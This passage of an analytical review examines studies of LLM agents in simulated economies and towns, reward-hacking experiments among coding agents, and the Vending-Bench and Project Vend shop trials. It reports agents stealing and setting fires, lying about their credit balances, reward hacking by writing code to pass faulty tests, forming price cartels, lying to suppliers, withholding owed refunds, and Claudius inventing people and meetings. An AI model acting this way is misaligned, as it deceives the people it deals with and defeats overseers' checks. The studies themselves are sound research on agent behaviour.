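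Some of the sorting may also reflect the players' guidance. HKUST's launch announcement attributes the success of the richest agent at the time to the patient guidance of the student who created it. A player who knows that education helps in the long run can tell an agent to study. Fan and colleagues found a small association between players' messages and changes in an agent's written description of itself, but they did not estimate the messages' effect on wealth. The correlation of 0.648 therefore describes the combined behavior of agents and their players.

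### Which parts of the planner helped

AIvilization's scaffold splits a long-term goal into branches, such as production, trade and study, and divides each branch into smaller tasks. Fan and colleagues compared the full planner, running without human steering, with two simpler versions. One had a single branch, and the other had several branches but no intermediate tasks. Each version had 80 agents per experiment.

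| Goal | Measure | Full planner | Single branch | No intermediate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make advanced goods and stay healthy | Education | 20.9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| | Net worth | 110,098 | 75,292 | 95,714 |
| Build wealth and education | Education | 125.3 | 103.6 | 158.5 |
| | Net worth | 240,054 | 163,843 | 259,514 |
| Try many different actions | Distinct actions | 66.0 | 65.4 | 42.1 |
| Make chips | Chips | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |

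The full planner had its clearest advantage in education under the first goal, where studying competed with several other demands. Its lead in net worth under that goal could be due to chance, because wealth varied so much between agents. Under the second goal, the version without intermediate tasks gained significantly more education, perhaps because studying requires little preparation and the extra planning interfered with it. All three versions made about the same number of chips.

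Fan and colleagues treat the 80 agents as independent cases and name repeated runs as a next step. But if the agents in an experiment shared a market, they affected each other's results, and the true uncertainty is larger than it would be for independent cases. None of the four goals requires an agent to make friends, keep a promise or reach an agreement, so the experiments tested planning for work and study but not social life.

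Another part of the scaffold makes it hard to attribute the agents' behaviour to the model. Before an agent acts, a simulator checks its plan against the rules of the game and repairs it, for instance by adding a meal or some sleep. The simulator changed between 90.6% and 100% of the plans, depending on the goal. In the chip experiment, it kept only 40.3% of the planned actions, and the typical plan became more than five times as long. The repair code may therefore have added steps that look like human prudence, such as eating before work and going to bed on time.

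### Why matching patterns is weak evidence

A simulated market can have realistic features even if its traders do not think. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced the people in a laboratory auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs could not pay more for a good than it was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost them. With this one restriction, the market achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Most of this efficiency came from the auction's rules, though an observer might have credited it to clever traders.

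*Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026), a study of simulated trading, notes that models of random traders fail to produce heavy tails and volatility clustering. AIvilization's match with these patterns is therefore better evidence than efficiency alone would be. But models that combine different types of simple trader also produce them, so the match does not require agents that reason like people.

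*Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets* (Cont, 2005) describes several ways to produce such patterns. In one model, traders switch between following price trends and expecting prices to return to their underlying value. When too many follow trends, the market becomes turbulent for a while. In a simpler model of Cont's own, clustering comes from traders' inertia. Cont warns that in complicated simulations "it is often not clear which aspect of the model is responsible" for a pattern. This warning applies especially to AIvilization, which has personalities, memories, recipes, schools and thousands of human players.

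The pricing formula creates most of the link between volume and volatility. In the fish example, buying one fish raises the price by about 2%, while buying ten raises it by about 23%. If nobody trades, the price does not move. The correlation is not perfect, because purchases and sales can cancel out within five minutes, but even agents that chose quantities at random would probably produce a positive one. Heavy tails could arise similarly if many quiet intervals alternate with an occasional bulk order.

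Cont also lists a pattern that Fan and colleagues do not measure. In real markets, except over very short periods, the direction of one price change is almost no help in predicting the direction of the next, because traders quickly exploit any regularity. Checking for this pattern would have been a more demanding test of whether AIvilization's agents notice opportunities for profit.

Inequality can arise without human-like agents too. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko argued in *Statistical mechanics of money* (2000) that money in a closed economy should settle into an exponential distribution, in which many people have little and a few have a lot. *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) describes a simulation that produces the same distribution when agents make payments of random size. This distribution has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, even though no agent in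 the simulation is more skilled or hard-working than another. The 2010 review also reports that real data show an exponential distribution for the majority of the population, so a simulation of random payments can match human data on this point.

Replacing the language models with simple programs, while leaving the rest of the environment unchanged, would directly test what the models contribute. If AIvilization's prices still had heavy tails and volatility clustering when random or rule-based agents did the trading, we could learn little about the models from the original match. Neither study made this comparison. Regmi and colleagues replaced one language model with another, and Fan and colleagues removed parts of the planner.

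The Pokhara grant test is harder to pass by accident. A program that bought the same lunch every day regardless of its bank balance would spend none of the grant, while people in the French experiment spent almost a quarter of theirs within a month. Fan and colleagues could run the same test by giving coins to randomly chosen agents, with the players' messages switched off so that the agents decided for themselves whether to spend or save.

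## Emergence World: five towns over fifteen days

Emergence World gives agents many more ways to help or harm one another than AIvilization, where agents trade with an automatic pool, or the simulated Nepalese town, where they could rarely start a conversation. Its agents can talk, publish, pay, vote, steal, punch and set fire to buildings. Emergence AI, a New York company, released the platform in May 2026 with a study of five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth mixed two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

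News reports focused on the crime figures, but Akkil and colleagues also measured friendships, gifts, inequality and lies. This makes it one of the few studies to measure both a community's economy and its social life.

### How an agent stays alive

Each town has more than 40 places and follows New York's time and weather. An agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. To recharge, it has to go home and spend credits. It starts with three credits and can earn more in regular grant rounds, where agents present their recent work and vote on who deserves the credits. It can also ask for credits as a gift or steal them. A theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and the victim and any bystanders know who did it.

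Agents have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places, such as the library for research and the police station for complaints. At the town hall, agents can propose almost anything, whereas the law-making agents in GovSim governed only a fishery. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it. A language model acting as administrator then carries it out, for example by amending the constitution, moving credits, or creating or deleting an agent.

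This process did not always work. Agents in the mixed town proposed a new resident called Lux, and the administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent days preparing a welcome. Akkil and colleagues list a claim about Lux among the town's confirmed cases of misinformation because no such agent existed, but the agent that made the claim may have believed it because the proposal was marked as implemented.

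### Rules against crime and roles that invite it

According to Akkil and colleagues, every agent received explicit rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the prompts they published are less clear. The prompts describe theft as illegal, physical violence as criminal and arson as an "extreme criminal act". But they also list punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, one of four needs an agent has to look after. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent could read as an invitation to play such a character. None of the constitution's five founding articles bans any of these acts, and the published prompts don't ban lying or hoarding.

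Some of the ten roles also encourage conflict. The conflict mediator's job is to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and the intelligence specialist is told to "Take what you can". In the Grok town, these two agents were punching each other within hours of the start, which broke a rule but fit their roles.

All the towns had the same prompts, so the differences between them still show that the models handled these mixed messages differently. But the number of crimes is a poor estimate of how often a model would break a clear rule in an ordinary job.

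### What the indicators measure

Akkil and colleagues defined eleven indicators. Survival is the number of agents alive at the end, and crimes are successful punches, thefts and fires. Others cover votes, new articles in the constitution, public writing, and how many of the town's buildings and tools the agents used.

Three indicators describe relationships. An agent can label its relationship with another agent using one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival or best friend. Ten agents can declare 10 × 9 = 90 relationships, because A's label for B is separate from B's label for A. Akkil and colleagues report the share of these 90 that agents declared, the number of types they used, and how evenly the relationships were spread across the types:

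evenness = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each *p* is one type's share of all declared relationships. Suppose a town has ten relationships, five with collaborators, three with friends and two with rivals. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so evenness is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If all ten were of one type, evenness would be 0.

The highest possible evenness score is 1 − 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of types. Agents in the Claude town used five types and scored 0.65 out of a possible 0.80, while agents in the Gemini town used nine and scored 0.68 out of a possible 0.89. Relative to these limits, the Claude town was slightly more even (81% against 77%), although its raw score was lower. A high score isn't necessarily good, because a town with equal numbers of friends and rivals scores higher than one where everybody is friends.

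The economic indicators are the Gini coefficient of the survivors' credits and the average number of credits each agent voluntarily gave to others per day. Akkil and colleagues also set target ranges. For example, they consider a town healthy if 55% to 85% of its votes are in favour, and they consider its economy to be working well if the Gini coefficient is below 0.40 and agents give away more than one credit a day each. They chose these ranges themselves and offer no data from human communities to support them.

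### Results by town

The table gives the main results. A dash means that Akkil and colleagues give no figure.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 237 or 352 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Declared relationships (of 90) | 32 | 43 | – | 1 | 34 |
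| Relationship types (of 20) | 5 | 9 | – | 1 | 12 |
| Evenness | 0.65 | 0.68 | – | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.59 |
| Credits given per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | – | – | 4.44 |
| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town, while the company's announcement, also by Akkil and colleagues, reports 352. Neither document explains the difference. The paper also gives two figures for the fires set by the town's most active arsonist, a Gemini agent called Flora, with 28 in one passage and 56 in another.

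The mixed town's Gini coefficient of 0.59 is hard to compare with the other towns' because it covers only three survivors. The highest possible value is 0.67 for three agents, compared with 0.90 for ten. One of the three survivors held roughly nine-tenths of the credits.

In the Claude town, 98% of votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues describe as a rubber stamp. The voting rules exaggerate the agreement. The proposer automatically counts as a supporter, so a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it, when up to three agents may not have voted. The town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 each, which suggests that most proposals passed this way. But opponents had as much chance to vote early as supporters, and hardly any votes went against a proposal, even though the prompt told agents not to vote for everything. The town probably had little dissent, though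 somewhat more than 2%.

All these figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same, but they did not publish figures from the other runs. They also warn against using the results to rank models. They chose cheaper models to save money, but the models were not equally cheap. Claude Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier, while GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of OpenAI's main model.

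The company has a commercial interest in the subject. In JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), its chief executive says that it works on autonomous AI, mainly for businesses. According to Verdict, the company concluded from the study that agents need stronger guardrails based on formal verification, or mathematical proof that software obeys certain rules. None of the five towns had such guardrails, so the study does not directly show how well they work. Akkil and colleagues did release their prompts and logs, so outsiders can check them.

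According to JDN, a second season began on 29 June 2026 with the same characters and roles. It added Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models and a series of unexpected events.

### Did crime destroy the Grok town?

Angelo (2026), in a Fortune article called *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported in the headline that Claude was the safest model, while Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. The numbers are accurate, but putting them together suggests that crime caused the extinction. The crime rates of the two most violent towns make this doubtful:

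- **Grok:** 183 crimes / (10 agents × 4 days) = 4.6 per agent per day
- **Gemini:** 683 crimes / (10 agents × 15 days) = 4.6 per agent per day

Both calculations use the ten agents that each town started with. Grok's true rate was higher, because some of its agents died during the four days and could no longer commit crimes. However, crimes made up a slightly larger share of all actions in the Gemini town (5.3%) than in the Grok town (4.6%). Although the two towns were about equally lawless, all the Grok agents died and all the Gemini agents survived. Among the peaceful towns, all the Claude agents survived, but all the GPT-5-mini agents died within a week.

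An agent dies only if it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it, so a punch cannot kill directly. Theft can leave a victim unable to pay for energy, and arson can keep an agent out of its home for four hours. Some agents also neglected themselves. One agent in the Grok town announced that it was dying and begged for one more credit while holding about 15, and it never recharged. The town ran on a version of Grok that does not reason before acting, which may have made it harder for agents to plan ahead. According to the company's announcement, agents in the GPT-5-mini town also did not take the actions they needed to survive. Akkil and colleagues don't say how each Grok agent died, so neglect is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the town's collapse.

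Akkil and colleagues obscure this similarity by labeling the Grok town a "collapse" and the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance". By their definitions, a town collapses when fewer than half of its agents are left, while the second label requires an intact population. All ten GPT-5-mini agents died, so that town collapsed too, as did the mixed town, where three agents survived.

Some later accounts departed further from the evidence. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that Claude and Gemini both maintained order, although the Gemini town had by far the most crimes. Yetman (2026), in *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision*, suggests that commercial models might also defy limits on pornography or illegal uses. The simulation is weak evidence for this because it was a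 game whose instructions list punching as a source of influence.

### Lies in the peaceful town

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. To find deceptions, Akkil and colleagues had a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, review all 70,489 actions in the five towns. They checked every action it flagged against the records of credits, votes and other events. Only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town were confirmed. Some of the others were true complaints about thefts, which the judge had misclassified as fabrications. The check could not find lies that the judge had missed.

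In a typical case, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit, although it still had unspent credits in the ledger. All 18 confirmed deceptions in the Claude town were of this kind. Akkil and colleagues excluded 11 other cases, in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had openly declared in the town.

The Claude town had 18 false pleas and the Grok town had four, but their daily rates were close, at 1.2 over 15 days and one over about four days. The totals also count repeated lies separately, so the same lie told to five neighbours counts as five deceptions. All 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

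The ledger can prove that a statement was false, but not that the agent intended to deceive. Two seconds after a transfer failed, one agent in the mixed town announced that it had sent the credit. It may have lied, or it may not have read the result. Repeated begging is harder to explain as a mistake, since an agent's prompt always includes its balance. But the Grok agent that begged while holding 15 credits gained little from its false plea, because it never used the credits it had.

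If a lie of this kind persuades a neighbour to send the credit, the payment counts as a voluntary transfer and also makes the town's economy look more active.

Agents' offers were an equally poor guide to what they did. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribes. No credits changed hands in one trade, and the recipient returned the credits in the other.

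### Did agents change in mixed company?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. They write in their announcement that Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The table gives offences as a share of all actions.

| Model | Town of its own | Mixed town |
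|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

The Claude figure for the mixed town comes from three offences in 8,168 actions. One agent, Kade, committed all three after Flora had burned down its home and burned the library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed none.

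In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions and committed no offences. At its mixed-town rate of three offences in 4,122 actions, it would have committed about 1.3. If offences occurred independently, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing none. Its three offences were all part of one quarrel, so the evidence that its behaviour differed between the towns is even weaker. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no offences either, which makes chance a less convincing explanation for the group. But nobody burned down their homes, so we don't know how they would have reacted to that. Kade's offences in the mixed town look more like retaliation against one agent than the adoption of a local custom.

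Grok's rate fell much more, from 4.6% to 0.4%. Akkil and colleagues attribute the drop to the restraining influence of a majority that rarely broke the rules. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they praise the Claude agents for doing research and building monuments despite a majority that often broke the rules. In fact, the Gemini agents Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences the paper counts in the mixed town.

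The Grok agents also had different jobs in the two towns. In their own town, they filled all ten roles, including conflict mediator. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent was the mediator, and the Grok agents were the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist. The drop could come partly from this change of roles and partly from having fewer neighbours who hit back, since much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation. Having fewer such neighbours could have changed the Grok agents' behaviour without their adopting new norms.

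The mixed town's crime count rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of its ten agents died, according to the announcement by Akkil and colleagues. They suggest that the town may have developed some restraint, but restraint is hardly needed to explain this, because so few agents were left to commit crimes or suffer them.

Mira, one of the agents that died, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was the only way left to preserve "coherence". A Guardian story, quoted in the forum post *ai agents inevitably commit crimes in simulated worlds*, compared Mira and Flora to Bonnie and Clyde. The company called Mira's vote a milestone, but Rehm's experiments with GovSim showed how easily a change of wording can lead agents to accept their own removal.

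Researchers could separate imitation from retaliation by placing the same agent, in the same role, in several towns that differ only in whether its neighbours steal from it as well as from each other. If the agent began to steal in a town where its neighbours stole only from each other, it would be copying them.

### Cheating that spreads among coding agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested peer influence under much tighter control. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the predictions and analyses in advance. The agents solved programming problems, with no town to live in or income to earn. One test in each problem was wrong, so correct code failed it. The agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests and that they could stop and report a problem. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned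 the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because some problems probably tempted agents more than others and would have led to both the first cheat and the later ones.

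A later experiment avoided this difficulty by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record. With one cheat instead of none, the share of agents who cheated rose from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The 44% starting rate is far above 7% because the team instructions included a statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they read that statement without seeing any cheat, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read it.

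A teammate's cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Approval mattered, because copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But even after an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Every agent in Emergence World already has a tool for stealing and doesn't need to be shown how to use it, so another agent's theft could influence it only by suggesting that stealing is allowed.

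Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the rest rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

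Warnings also worked better when the cheat had not already been approved. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was labelled as accepted.

These results are much stronger evidence than the mixed town that agents can change their behavior because of what they see others do. They do not support the claim about Claude. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Claude model Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found the opposite order, with the older Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

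## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: one job in simulation and in an office

In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, published a simulation of a vending machine business. Within about two months, one of its agents was running a real shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The two projects come closer than any of the communities described so far to testing the same kind of agent on the same job in simulation and in reality.

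### How the simulated machine works

*Vending-Bench* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and emails them. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o writes a reply using information about the company from the web. Orders arrive a few days later. When asked, a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices.

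Customers in the simulation cannot speak, and a program calculates how much they buy. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a normal number of daily sales and an elasticity, which determines how sharply sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a soda costs the agent $1, has a reference price of $2 and normally sells ten cans a day. With an elasticity of 1, a price 20% higher cuts sales by 20%, so at $2.40 the agent sells eight cans and makes a profit of $11.20, compared with $10 at the reference price. With an elasticity of 2, it would sell six cans and make $8.40. The program also adjusts sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer, and adds some random variation.

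The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and needs notes to recall anything older. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes uncollected cash and unsold goods at their wholesale price.

### The first results

Andon Labs ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the task did the same job once, for five hours. These are some of the results from early 2025, for models that are now several generations old.

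| Participant | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

The human's run covered only 67 simulated days, so the comparison favours models that ran longer. The human gained about $5 a day. The figures for o3-mini imply runs of roughly 107 days and a gain of about $4 a day, so its narrow lead over the human probably comes from the extra time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about $14 a day, so it would still be ahead if the runs were equally long.

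However, much of this wealth was never turned into cash. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the original $500. The run with the highest net worth did not, and in it Claude kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

The worst runs usually began with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. The agent told its helper to stock the machine on the morning an order was due, but the goods came later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. Instead, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent demanded $30,926.50 from a supplier that had delivered.

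A full memory does not explain these breakdowns well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs later installed real vending machines in several offices and used what it learned to make a harder version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*. In this version, suppliers may overcharge or deliver something other than what they promised, shipments can be late, and a trusted supplier can go out of business. Unhappy customers can write to demand refunds. Agents also have better tools for notes and reminders. Each run lasts a simulated year, and the score is the bank balance at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts.

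The table shows average balances as of late September 2026.

| Model | Runs | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 |

The best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the breakdowns of 2025 no longer determine which models rank highest. According to Andon Labs, the leaders also stand out for finding goods at low prices. Newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and that Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422.

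Other researchers have simulated a supermarket and several kinds of online store. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews these tests, points out that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. An agent might make a large profit by forecasting demand well or by cheating its suppliers, and only its emails and notes would show the difference.

### Price-fixing and false quotes

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. The agents know that their rivals are AI systems but not which models they are, because each uses a human pseudonym, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Opus 5's score of $11,182 comes from running a machine alone, though some reports,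 including TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, present it as the model's balance against competitors.

The July agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. This made Sol the cheapest seller on the street and lowered its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64.

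Agents sometimes treated such deals as routine. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email in which Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. In its private reasoning, Claude listed this message between placing an order and checking its balance. The study compares the factual claims in such emails with the simulator's records, then has a model judge check the sender's reasoning for signs of intent. The reasoning provides evidence of intent, which the ledger in Emergence World could not.

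Price-fixing varies a lot between models. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In the four games Opus 5.5 played against GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, none of the three models colluded, and Sol won three of those games.

However, all three deceived suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the correct figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

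Deceit can clearly raise earnings in this environment, but a high score does not require it. GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance, and Andon Labs found no lies in its runs. Among the Claude models, better behaviour has sometimes coincided with lower earnings. Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it also took part in fewer price cartels.

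The instructions probably encourage some of this conduct, since they tell the agent that only its final bank balance counts. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a simulated customer who complained about an expired Snickers bar, then withheld it because "every dollar matters". A shop owner who wanted honest service would have to ask for it, or at least include it in the agent's score.

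### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the real shop's first month, in the spring of that year. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, an office messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the supply side was partly staged.

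The customers were Anthropic employees, and many of them enjoyed testing the agent. They talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes, and it lowered other prices after quoting them. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

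One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought a large batch and sold it at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator that had the same drink for free.

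Claudius refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant ordinary requests, and also blames poor tools and memory.

Claudius also invented facts. For a time, it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee it had made up. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fools' Day, invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as a prank, and went back to work. The shop ended the month with a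 loss.

### A manager, more tools and more sites

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, reports a clear improvement. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

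Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. A second agent that designed custom clothing and other merchandise also helped, partly because its job was separate from selling snacks.

A third agent, the chief executive "Seymour Cash", was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. On some nights, the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence".

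People could still mislead the agents. Cash eagerly agreed to an engineer's proposal for a contract to lock in a January price for onions, but dropped the idea when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir had been elected the real head of the business.

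Anthropic also let Wall Street Journal reporters test both versions of the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and the business collapsed. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the reporters persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

### What the simulation had missed

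The first simulation had already shown that agents could lose track of events, invent an explanation and act on it, so anyone who had read its records could have expected something similar in the office. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's emails to the FBI resemble Claudius's messages to security, although a late delivery set off the emails and Anthropic could not identify the cause of the messages.

Vending-Bench could not have shown how easily customers would talk Claudius into a discount. Its agent negotiates with suppliers, but its customers are a formula that responds to prices and products. A formula cannot plead, joke, ask for a tungsten cube or falsely report the result of a vote. In the office, customers did most of the talking and Andon Labs played the supplier. An agent that could not say no to customers would lose money in the office but not in the simulation.

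Vending-Bench 2 closed part of this gap by adding suppliers who are dishonest and customers who demand refunds, and the Arena added rivals that break agreements. Andon Labs' description of the new version does not mention customers who chat, ask for favours or pretend to have authority, the kinds of customers who cost Claudius the most money.

The agents in the office gave customers too much, while several later agents in the simulation refused refunds that they owed. Newer models may be tougher, or agents may behave differently when told to maximise the bank balance than in a friendly office chat. Andon Labs could test this by putting the requests that employees sent to Claudius into the simulation, with the same model and instructions. If the agent gave fewer discounts there, the setting would matter, but if it gave as many, the original simulation had only lacked customers who made such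 requests.

### What one shop can predict

In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than the human on average, but only three of its five runs increased its net worth, so it is not very surprising that a single real shop lost money. The office shop also used a newer Claude model with different tools, and its customers were unusual because they were employees of an AI company who tried to outwit the shopkeeper.

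The later profits are just as hard to explain. Claudius's model, tools and instructions changed during the experiment, new agents joined Claudius, and Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clear boundary between the phases. Many employees also grew tired of pressing for deals, which would have reduced the shop's losses even if Claudius had become no better at refusing them. Scores on Vending-Bench rose as newer models came out, but the office results cannot show how much of the shop's recovery came from the better model.

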